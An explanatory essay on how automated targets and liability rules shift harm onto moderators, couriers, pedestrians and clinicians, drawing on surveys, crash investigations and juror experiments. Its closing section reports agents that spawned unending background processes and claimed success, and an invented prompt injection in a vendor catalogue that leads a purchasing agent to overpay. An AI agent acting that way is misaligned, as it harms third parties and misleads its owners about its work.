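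The experiment defined safety as fewer crashes and near misses for the courier. A route through a busy pedestrian street could score well on that measure because it has no trucks, while exposing more pedestrians to a courier hurrying on an e-bike. To protect both groups, a platform would have to count pedestrians' injuries when rating streets.

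## How content filters concentrate distress on moderators and data workers

Unlike picking rates and delivery deadlines, which exist to move goods faster, content filters exist to protect people. They keep violent and abusive posts away from social media users and reduce the total number of these posts that anyone has to look at. However, a filter can't judge every post, and the people who check the rest may each see far more harmful material in a day than they would without the filter.

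### From a post to a decision

A content moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Moderators share this work with a classifier, which is software that estimates how likely a post is to be harmful. A typical system works like this:

1. The classifier scores each new post.
2. Software removes posts that score above an upper threshold and leaves up posts that score below a lower one.
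3. Posts with scores in between go into a queue for moderators, together with posts that users have reported.
4. A moderator looks at each post in the queue and decides whether to remove it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, put the usual time for a decision at about 10 to 30 seconds.
5. The platform uses the moderators' decisions as labeled examples to train the classifier.

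Platforms still need people because many decisions depend on context. A photograph of a corpse, for example, may glorify a killing or document a war crime. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a moderator assesses 700 to 2,000 of these harder cases a day.

Developers need similar labels to make chatbots safe. Before software can recognize a description of sexual abuse, someone has to read many such descriptions and mark them. The developer can then use the software to screen a chatbot's training text or its replies. According to *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), workers in Kenya did this labeling for ChatGPT. OpenAI sent passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to their employer, the outsourcing company Sama.

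Labelers may see a higher proportion of harmful material than moderators do, because the developer may choose the material for being harmful. But a developer can reuse finished labels, while a moderation queue refills every day. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, warn that similar risks could arise in red-teaming, where people try to provoke a model into producing harmful output so that the developer can fix the model.

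### Less exposure in total, more for each moderator

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, 20,000 of them harmful, and a moderator can review 500 posts a day. A filter removes 15,000 of the harmful posts, misses 1,000, and sends 10,000 posts to moderators, including the other 4,000 harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the filter removes no harmless posts and that moderators make no mistakes.

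| | People review everything | Filter and people |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that people review | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful posts among them | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Days of work | 2,000 | 20 |
| Harmful posts per moderator per day | 10 | 200 |
| Harmful posts left up | 0 | 1,000 |

Total exposure falls by 80%, but each remaining moderator sees 20 times as many harmful posts a day. The reason is simple:

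harmful posts per day = posts reviewed per day × harmful share of the queue

Without the filter, this is 500 × 2% = 10. With it, the figure is 500 × 40% = 200.

The increase comes from the 974,000 harmless posts that the filter clears, which used to fill most of a moderator's day. If the filter removed only the same 15,000 harmful posts and left everything else for people to check, moderators would see about 2.5 harmful posts a day.

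A better filter could therefore make a moderator's day easier or harder. Compare two possible improvements:

- The filter learns to remove 3,000 more of the harmful posts in the queue. People then review 7,000 posts, which takes 14 days of work, and each moderator sees about 71 harmful posts a day.
- The filter learns to clear 5,000 more of the harmless posts. People then review 5,000 posts, which takes 10 days of work, and each moderator sees 400 harmful posts a day.

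Both versions miss the same 1,000 posts. An operator that counts only errors and labor costs would choose the second.

The operator could also divide the queue among more people. If 400 people each reviewed 25 posts a day, they would see 10 harmful posts each, the same number as without the filter. The reviews would take each person about 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The total hours of moderation would not change, but the operator would have to train 400 people instead of 20 and find other work for them for the rest of the day.

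Sharing the queue among more moderators reduces total distress only if later posts are more distressing than earlier ones, so that the 200th harmful post of the day causes more distress than the 10th. If the first few posts cause most of the distress, sharing it would spread the harm to more people.

The number of posts in the example doesn't measure distress. A real queue may contain many insults and scams that break the rules but upset nobody, and posts that are hard to classify may be milder or worse than those the classifier removes.

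### What moderators' targets leave out

A platform wants to show its users few harmful posts and to review posts cheaply, so moderators are given targets for accuracy and speed. *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) notes that employers can expect moderators to be right in more than 95% of cases and to review up to 1,000 items a shift. Neither target accounts for what moderators have to see, although this exposure is easy to measure because moderators' decisions show how many harmful posts each has viewed.

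Some targets also discourage moderators from protecting themselves. One tool hides disturbing details by turning part of an image gray, but a former TikTok moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that anyone who used it would miss violations and lose accuracy. Warehouse workers face the same problem when they fetch a step stool, because the safer method lowers their score.

Another TikTok moderator described finishing the hour's 20 videos and then refreshing an empty queue. Managers tracked how often each moderator was using the system, called the "utilization rate", and sent letters to people whose rate fell too low. A moderator who finished early therefore could not use the spare time to recover.

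The arrangement meets all three parts of the test when compared with using the same filter but sharing the queue among more moderators, if heavier daily exposure raises a moderator's expected harm. The platform hits its targets, the few moderators who do all the reviewing face more risk, and the platform saves the cost of training others to share the work. The surveys of moderators' health provide evidence on whether heavier exposure raises expected harm.

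### Surveys of moderators' health

Researchers have only recently begun to measure moderators' well-being, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found little agreement about what to measure. Three surveys used the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 11 or more suggests a clinical level of distress, 13 or more is associated with depression, and 20 or more counts as moderate-to-severe or severe.

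| Survey | Who answered | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 167 moderators, most often in Europe | 34.6% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators at one company, mostly in Asia | 24.4% |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | 55% |

Spence and colleagues also found that 53.0% of the moderators they surveyed scored at a clinical level. They recruited participants through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. The percentage may be too high if moderators who felt traumatized were more eager to answer, or too low if very unwell moderators avoided a survey about their work.

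Spence and DeMarco reduced this problem by surveying a single company with about 200 moderators, 80% of whom answered. Between about 20% and 40% of the company's moderators had at least moderate-to-severe distress, depending on how many of the 40 or so who did not answer were that distressed. The true figure could be higher if people hid their distress in a survey that their employer had passed on to them.

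At this company, 34% scored 13 or more, compared with 48% in the earlier survey. Self-selection or the type of work could explain the difference. The company moderates content for the entertainment industry, and 44% of its moderators saw distressing content less than once a month or never. Half of those who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved.

The African survey has the most worrying results and the greatest risk of self-selection. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' online groups, and many members also belonged to a union. All 49 Meta moderators surveyed had left the job. The researchers did not approach current moderators, who worked at a secret new site and might have faced scrutiny for taking part.

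#### Comparing moderators with other people

None of these three surveys had a control group, so it is hard to say how much distress the job adds. The normal score is also uncertain, since Spence and DeMarco cite an average CORE-10 score of 4.7 in the general population, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. The average at Spence and DeMarco's company was 10.7, which is more than twice the first figure but only slightly above the second. The African average of 21.9 is more than twice the higher figure.

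Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labeled ordinary data or did technical support, all in the Seattle area. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Trained interviewers assessed everyone for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories and constant alertness to danger. Since 2013, the main American diagnostic manual has accepted repeated exposure to traumatic details through a screen as a possible cause of the disorder, but only when the exposure is part of a person's work.

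The results depended on the method:

- On a questionnaire, 5 of the 19 moderators scored high enough for probable PTSD. In interviews, only 1 of them met the criteria, and nobody in the comparison group did.
- In interviews, 3 moderators had a current mood disorder, such as depression, while nobody in the comparison group did.
- Eleven moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with 7 of the 26 other workers.
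- Problem drinking was more common in the comparison group.

The paper describes moderators as about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure is based on three people. The moderators' past depression could also have begun before they took the job, because the researchers did not assess anyone before then.

The same paper reports a questionnaire survey of 166 moderators who worked for international contractors. Of these, 26% had probable PTSD and 48% had probable depression. The questionnaire and interview results differed so much in Seattle that the 26% should not be treated as a rate of diagnosed PTSD. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis.

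#### Does more exposure mean more distress?

Moderators who see distressing content more often tend to report more distress. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, those exposed daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those exposed weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group differed from those exposed less often by only about 0.2 points. In the African survey, moderators exposed several times a day scored about 5.4 points higher than those rarely exposed, after adjusting for other factors.

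Gauthier and colleagues instead asked moderators how many hours they spent on distressing content, and found no clear link between those hours and PTSD or depression. But most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because employers set limits. Hardly any spent eight, so the study can't show what eight hours a day would do.

None of these surveys can measure the effect of an increase from 10 harmful posts a day to 200, because both amounts count as daily exposure and the number of posts each person saw wasn't recorded. Platforms have that number in their records and could link it to confidential health surveys.

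In the survey by Spence and colleagues, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant after they accounted for support from colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. They conclude that support protects moderators. This fits the data, but distressed people may also feel less supported, and the jobs with the most exposure may offer the least support.

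African moderators described further pressures in interviews. Many had moved to another country for jobs whose advertisements mentioned customer service or translation. Some found that their work permits had expired, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. A filter did not cause these problems, so what moderators saw does not explain all the distress in the African survey.

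Distress may also continue after the job ends. Former TikTok moderators in Africa averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, compared with 17.2 for current ones. The gap may reflect lasting trauma, or the most distressed people may have been the most likely to leave. Unemployment probably contributes too, since former moderators who had found other work scored about 4 points lower than those who had not.

### The Kenyan court case

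The best-known diagnoses come from a lawsuit that 185 former Facebook moderators brought in Kenya. Psychiatric assessments of 144 of them found severe PTSD in most. The findings became public when The Guardian reported them in December 2024, as Abdelkadir and colleagues note.

A clinical assessment is stronger evidence than a short questionnaire, and 144 is a large number of people. But the moderators obtained these diagnoses for litigation, which affects what they can show:

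- People who are ill have more reason to sue, so the claimants probably had worse health than other moderators. The results therefore don't tell us how common PTSD is among moderators in general.
- Claimants may receive more compensation if their symptoms are severe. This does not mean that anyone exaggerated, but an examiner whom both sides had agreed on would be more convincing.
- The claimants had also lost their jobs, and some moderators in the region come from places at war. Either could add to their symptoms.

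The last point concerns the cause of the illness, not whether the moderators are ill. To separate the causes, an examiner would need to know what each person saw at work, what happened to them outside it and what their mental health was like before they started. Employers could have recorded this last item when hiring, but several moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that recruiters never assessed it.

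Other cases have ended in moderators' favor. Meta agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators, and Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was work-related. Abdelkadir and colleagues report that moderators in Africa were still taking legal action against platforms and their contractors in early 2026.

### The case for automation

Many people would argue for more automation, because nobody has to see the posts that software handles. In the example, the filter spares people 16,000 views of harmful posts, so the total harm may be lower even if the 20 days of remaining work are much harder. Moderators have also asked for more automation, and one told Abdelkadir and colleagues that some posts "should not be handled by human beings at all".

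The reply is right about the total, but it doesn't settle how a platform should treat the people who remain. They have to look at whatever the software can't decide, which is why Spence and DeMarco consider filtering a limited remedy. Another moderator suggested a separate queue for the most dangerous material, with longer breaks for the few people who check it. That would keep the benefit of automation and use some of the savings to protect them.

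#### Blurring and other ways to soften images

Meta lets moderators blur images or turn them gray. Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to judge blurred, gray or unaltered images and measured their mood, anxiety and intrusive memories. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports that altering the images did not reduce harm.

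McDonough and colleagues tested another common piece of advice, to imagine bulletproof glass in front of the screen. They randomly assigned 202 people to judge 32 images with or without this instruction. The instruction made no difference to intrusive memories, anxiety or mood.

Random assignment makes these trials good at isolating the effect of each method. But the participants were mostly members of the public who saw a few dozen images in one sitting, so the trials can't rule out a benefit over months of work.

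An earlier study that Lewitzka and colleagues review did use real moderators, who worked with ordinary images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two. Positive mood improved among the 76 people who saw gray images and worsened among the 37 who saw blurred ones, apparently because the blur was frustrating. Negative mood didn't change in either group. No group kept seeing ordinary images for all four weeks, so something other than the altered images may have affected mood.

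#### Training and counseling

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, gives its moderators resilience training during paid time and screens applicants for their ability to cope. Its own researchers followed 311 moderators (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*). Average symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, stayed almost level at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose by about one point on a similar scale. The researchers suggest the program may help keep moderators stable.

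The evidence for this is weak. Everyone received the training, so the scores might have stayed level without it. Only 131 of the 311 people answered the last survey, and those who left may have been the most distressed. The first survey came up to three months after people started work, so it could have missed early harm.

Average perceived stress was also higher among people who had worked for about a year (15.1, in the "moderate" range) than among those in their first three months (12.0, in the "low" range). Savio and colleagues could not directly test whether stress rose over time, because nobody answered the stress questions at both points.

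The company argues that denying some moderators the training to create a control group would be unethical. It could still learn more by comparing two programs, as Savio and colleagues suggest, or by introducing a new program at some sites a few months before others.

Employers always offer moderators some mental health support, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), but its quality varies. Some directly employed moderators in Britain and the United States can get good help whenever they need it. TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their wellness breaks to see the psychologist.

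At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 61% of moderators said the well-being service made them feel valued or heard. People who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. About 31% were at least somewhat concerned about confidentiality, and they were more distressed than the others. African moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that what they said in counseling had reached their managers. One moderator calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see about 42 people a day, when more than 200 were working.

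#### Limits on exposure

A daily limit on how many harmful posts each moderator views would address the problem in the example most directly, but none of these trials tested one. Gauthier and colleagues call for studies of such limits. A platform could lower the limit at some sites first and compare moderators' health across sites, using interviews as well as questionnaires. It should also record how many people share the work, since a lower limit means more people see some harmful posts.

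### Who decides the conditions

Platforms often outsource moderation to contractors, so the company that sets the accuracy target may not employ the people who have to meet it. Outsourcing can also keep moderators' injuries out of the platform's figures. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed a TikTok moderator who said that the platform's training always emphasized wellness, but that at the contractor it was "just working, working, working".

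Platforms can also move moderation work to another country. Facebook, now Meta, hired Sama to moderate posts from sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and Sama brought workers from several countries to Kenya. Meta has since moved this work to another contractor in Ghana, where conditions are worse, according to Abdelkadir and colleagues. TikTok began moderating in Kenya in 2023. Kenya's government wants outsourcing to create a million jobs over five years, which gives it a reason not to impose costs that might drive the industry away.

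A platform could require better conditions wherever the work is done. Abdelkadir and colleagues recommend that platforms write anonymous quarterly surveys of moderators' well-being into their contracts and use the results to enforce minimum standards. The contractor should not run these surveys. Moderators reported that when platform representatives visited, the contractor chose quiet employees to meet them, and a manager might follow a visitor to the toilet to prevent private conversations.

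## How blame lands on the person with the least control

A platform that outsources moderation may also leave the contractor liable for moderators' injuries. Liability can shift this way while the number of injuries stays the same. Suppose a delivery platform's couriers have ten crashes a month, each costing 20,000 yuan in treatment and compensation. If the platform employs the couriers and has to cover these costs, it pays 200,000 yuan a month. If the couriers become independent contractors who have to cover the costs themselves, the platform pays nothing for the same ten crashes.

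The three-part test applies to such cases if H includes an outsider's expected legal and medical bills. The platform meets its cost target, the couriers' expected bills rise, and the platform saves the money that the couriers now pay.

Moving liability can also lead to more injuries later. As in the pace example, an operator that pays a smaller share of the injury cost has less reason to set a slower pace or a later deadline next time.

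### Supervisors who take the blame for a machine

People who supervise an automated system often take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but expects those perceptions to influence liability.

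One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The nose was soon so high that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

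American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it gives that time and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

Elish also discusses an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error that implied it had not. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish concludes that supervisors are more likely to take the blame when they had some sign of trouble and the accident made the news at once. Her cases illustrate the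 pattern but can't show how common it is.

#### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

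- The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. At 45 miles an hour, it was about 370 feet away. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- By the time the software determined that a crash was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that situation and to rely on the safety driver.
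- The safety driver had been looking down toward her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. When Volvo simulated the crash with those systems on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 runs.

Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with the victim's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

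The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this conclusion highly surprising given what the agency had found about Uber. But the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its chairman described the collision as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company (quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*). The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, regulators and the state. For example, it asked Arizona to require developers to plan for inattentive safety drivers before testing.

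The safety driver in the Tempe crash was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she had real control. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been paying attention, and FreightWaves reports that she was streaming a television show. But the NTSB also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when people watch a machine that usually works. Uber could have planned for this, and it decided how the car braked and how many people rode in it, but only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

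### Contractors who pay for fines and injuries

In many countries, employers must insure their employees against injuries at work and are liable for harm that employees negligently cause on the job. Usually, neither rule covers independent contractors. A platform that hires couriers as contractors can therefore set their deadlines without being liable if one of them crashes while trying to meet a deadline.

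Contractors may also pay for the platform's own mistakes. Seow and Zhang (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, describe a Meituan courier who delivered a meal on time. A glitch made the app record the delivery as late and automatically fine him half of his earnings.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues, in the online appendix to *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* (2026), collect similar accounts from several countries. New York couriers reported penalties for delays caused by restaurants or traffic, and one said the apps aren't liable if something happens on the road. A courier in China spent more than 80 yuan of his own money to buy a customer's meal so that the order would not count as late. The researchers chose these accounts to show how penalties work, so we can't infer from them how common such cases are.

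Contractor status can also leave injured pedestrians to pay their own costs. A pedestrian hit by an employed courier can usually claim against the employer. If the courier is a contractor, the pedestrian may be able to claim only against the courier, who may have no insurance or savings.

### Customers who agree to check the output

A company that sells an AI system can require its customers to check everything the system produces. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, an interview study about pathology, cites an analysis of machine-learning tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Nearly half of the tools were sold as aids to clinicians, with statements that stressed the clinician's responsibility for the final decision or limited reliance on the tool.

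Elish gives the example of Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automated lane change by using the turn signal. The car would steer, but tapping the signal would make changing lanes the driver's decision, even if the driver had not looked properly.

Terms that require customers to check an AI system's output can prevent harm when customers have the time and skill to do so. A pathologist who treats the software as a second opinion will catch some of its errors. But suppose a hospital buys software so that each radiologist can read twice as many scans. If the terms require radiologists to examine every scan as carefully as before, the hospital can either follow the terms and lose the time it hoped to save, or ignore them and leave its radiologists liable for errors they had no time to find.

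A contract between a developer and a hospital does not bind the patient, who can still try to sue the developer. However, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, noted that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. A later review, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, found that traditional doctrine still places liability on clinicians and that the law on shared decisions is unsettled. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

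### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Randomized experiments show that an AI system's advice changes how people judge a clinician's mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. They acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. For the brain bleed, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

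| What the jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses abnormalities | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. It is reasonable to blame someone more for ignoring a warning, but how much more depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the AI flags 18 of these together with 98 healthy scans. A radiologist who overruled every flag would be right 84% of the time (98 ÷ 116). A juror who hears only about one correct flag that the radiologist overruled will probably overestimate how careless the radiologist was.

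Blame also depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. However, the radiologist or the hospital has to find time to read every scan twice.

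A second group of experiments concerns treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

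| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The German physicians' 6.07 appears in the article as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

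Comparing ratings of the same dose with and without the AI's support isolates the effect of its advice. Among Americans in 2020, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose. In 2023, it raised the rating by only 0.42 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. German physicians rated an unusual dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but German adults rated it about the same either way.

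Both groups of experiments suggest that doctors can often reduce their legal risk by doing what the AI recommends. This gives them a reason to defer to it even when their own judgment is better, and patients would bear the consequences.

The experiments are limited because participants read a short description instead of sitting through a trial with expert witnesses. Participants also judged only the clinician, so the results don't show how a jury would divide blame among a clinician, a hospital and a developer.

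### Should the platform or the courier pay the fine?

Moving a penalty from one party to another can change how often people get hurt. *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* studies this with a mathematical model of a delivery platform. Decisions come in three stages:

1. The government sets one fine for the courier and another for the platform, payable when a delivery ends in a traffic incident.
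2. The platform sets the delivery fee and the courier's pay. In the main version, the courier's pay is a fixed share of the fee.
3. The customer decides whether to order, and the courier decides whether to accept and how fast to ride.

Customers will pay less if they have to wait longer. If the order is worth v to a customer and each minute of waiting costs the customer c, then:

longest wait the customer accepts = (v − fee) ÷ c

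A higher fee therefore requires a faster delivery. If the ride takes less than the time needed at a safe speed, the risk is:

chance of an incident = 1 − (actual time ÷ safe time)

An incident also costs the courier and the platform their income from the order. Couriers accept an order only if they expect to earn at least as much per minute as they could elsewhere.

Two invented orders show what the fines do. For both, the safe time is 12 minutes, and the courier gets half the fee and could earn a third of a yuan a minute elsewhere. Order A is worth 13 yuan to its customer, who loses 0.5 yuan for each minute of waiting. Order B is worth 20 yuan, and its customer loses 1 yuan a minute. The table gives the delivery time, with the chance of an incident in brackets. The chances are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

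| | No fine | Courier fined 1 yuan | Platform fined 2 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 10 minutes (17%) | 8 minutes (33%) | 10 minutes (17%) |
| Order B | 10 minutes (17%) | 10 minutes (17%) | 12 minutes (0%) |

Fining the courier makes order A more dangerous. Without a fine, the customer pays 8 yuan and the courier gets 4, the least a courier will accept. With the fine, the platform has to raise the pay to 4.5 yuan and the fee to 9, and a customer who pays 9 yuan will wait only 8 minutes. If the fine were higher than about 1.05 yuan, no courier would take the order at any fee.

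Fining the platform makes order B safer. The platform can charge 10 yuan for a 10-minute delivery but only 8 yuan for a 12-minute one. Allowing for incidents, it expects to earn 4.17 yuan from the fast delivery and 4.00 yuan from the safe one, so it chooses the fast one. A fine of 2 yuan lowers expected earnings from the fast delivery to 3.83 yuan and doesn't change those from the safe one, so the platform chooses the safe one instead.

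The paper's general results follow the same logic, but they come with conditions:

- A higher platform fine never makes deliveries riskier. It makes them safer when the platform is promising speed in order to charge more, as with order B.
- A higher courier fine can make deliveries riskier, as with order A. In a version where the platform sets the fee and the pay separately, a large enough courier fine leaves only safe deliveries, but some customers lose the service.
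- Lower courier fines let the platform serve more customers, because couriers accept longer or worse-paid trips.
- Fining only the platform is best for everyone's combined welfare under certain conditions, for example when customers are impatient relative to their distance from the restaurant. The fine must also not be too high, or the platform will turn down orders that are worth delivering.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues report an exception in the appendix. If the chance of an incident rises only slowly with speed, couriers choose to speed for the extra income, and fining them helps.

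Part of the case against fining couriers is assumed in the main model. In it, couriers never arrive later than promised, and the greater chance of losing the fee cancels out any extra income from speeding. They therefore speed only because the customer won't wait. The researchers base this on couriers' testimony, which is plausible but comes mostly from couriers with complaints.

The researchers used data from a Chinese platform to choose realistic numbers for the model, but did not test a real fine. In one calculation with these numbers, the highest fine considered lowered the share of deliveries with some risk of an incident only from 90% to slightly above 80%. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Delivery*, notes that extra penalties for Chinese couriers had not reduced violations and accidents. Deliveries were increasing at the same time, so the penalties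 may still have had some effect.

### Rules and rulings that send liability back

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through an intersection and hit two people standing beside a parked car, killing one of them. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

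This driver, like the safety driver in Tempe, was looking away from the road, but the Florida jury did not decide liability on that inattention alone. A company that tells drivers to stay alert can still be liable if its design makes it easy for them not to. This was a single verdict, reached more than six years after the crash, and other juries may decide differently.

Since January 2025, Singapore's Platform Workers Act has required delivery and ride-hailing platforms to insure their workers against work injuries at the same level as employees. An injured courier can receive compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. This raises the platform's share of the cost, but it will lead to longer delivery deadlines only if platforms with more injuries pay higher premiums. The insurance doesn't cover pedestrians hit by couriers.

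In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help people who never agreed to the developer's terms of use. The bill was only a discussion draft as of early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The case for leaving some liability with users and drivers

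Drivers, couriers and clinicians also decide how careful to be. If the platform pays for every crash, a courier has less reason to put their phone away. Couriers still have a reason to protect themselves, but that reason doesn't account for the harm a crash could do to pedestrians.

Splitting the cost of harm between the courier and the platform by a fixed percentage may not solve the problem. Suppose a courier can prevent 4 yuan of expected harm per trip by ignoring the phone, which costs the courier 3 yuan in missed orders. The platform can prevent another 6 yuan of harm by allowing more time, which costs it 4 yuan. Both precautions are worth taking, but the courier will take the first only if they pay at least 75% of the cost of harm, and the platform will take the second only if it pays at least about 67%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split gives both of them enough reason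 to act.

A rule based on fault can do better. If the courier pays only for crashes that happen while they are riding carelessly, and the platform pays for all the others, the courier has a strong reason to be careful. The platform then expects to pay for the crashes that still happen, so it has a reason to allow more time for deliveries.

This rule works only if a court can tell what careful riding would have looked like and whether it was possible. If a platform sets deadlines that couriers can meet only by running red lights, a court that considers only whether the courier ran the light will blame the courier every time, and the platform will have no reason to change the deadlines. To avoid this, the court has to ask whether a careful courier could have arrived on time. The same question applies to a radiologist with too many scans to check and to a safety driver who has to watch an empty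 road for hours.

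## Language-model agents that finish a task at other people's expense

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by using tools, such as a file editor, an email account or a payment system. After each step, the model reads the result and chooses the next step.

In a warehouse or on a delivery platform, people can often trace an injury to a number that the operator's system set, such as a work rate or a promised delivery time. The operator of a language-model agent may set only the goal, and the agent may reach it in a way that nobody designed or reviewed. Unlike a warehouse picker who skips the step stool to save time, an agent that takes a shortcut can't get hurt, so people bear all of the risk.

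*Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that agents have a designated owner but constantly deal with other people and agents, whom their actions may affect. In one case study, agents turned short-lived requests into background processes with no stopping point and reported success.

### One order and the people it affects

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "externality of action" for harm that an agent's actions cause to people who had no part in authorizing them. In their invented example, an agent buys supplies for a manufacturer and may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

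If every order is for the full 50,000 rupees, the effects are:

- The vendor takes in 2 million rupees, about 333,000 more than the goods are worth on the market.
- The manufacturer overpays by that 333,000.
- The rival loses up to 1.67 million rupees in sales, even though it was cheaper.
- The manufacturer's workers may face more danger if the goods matter for safety.

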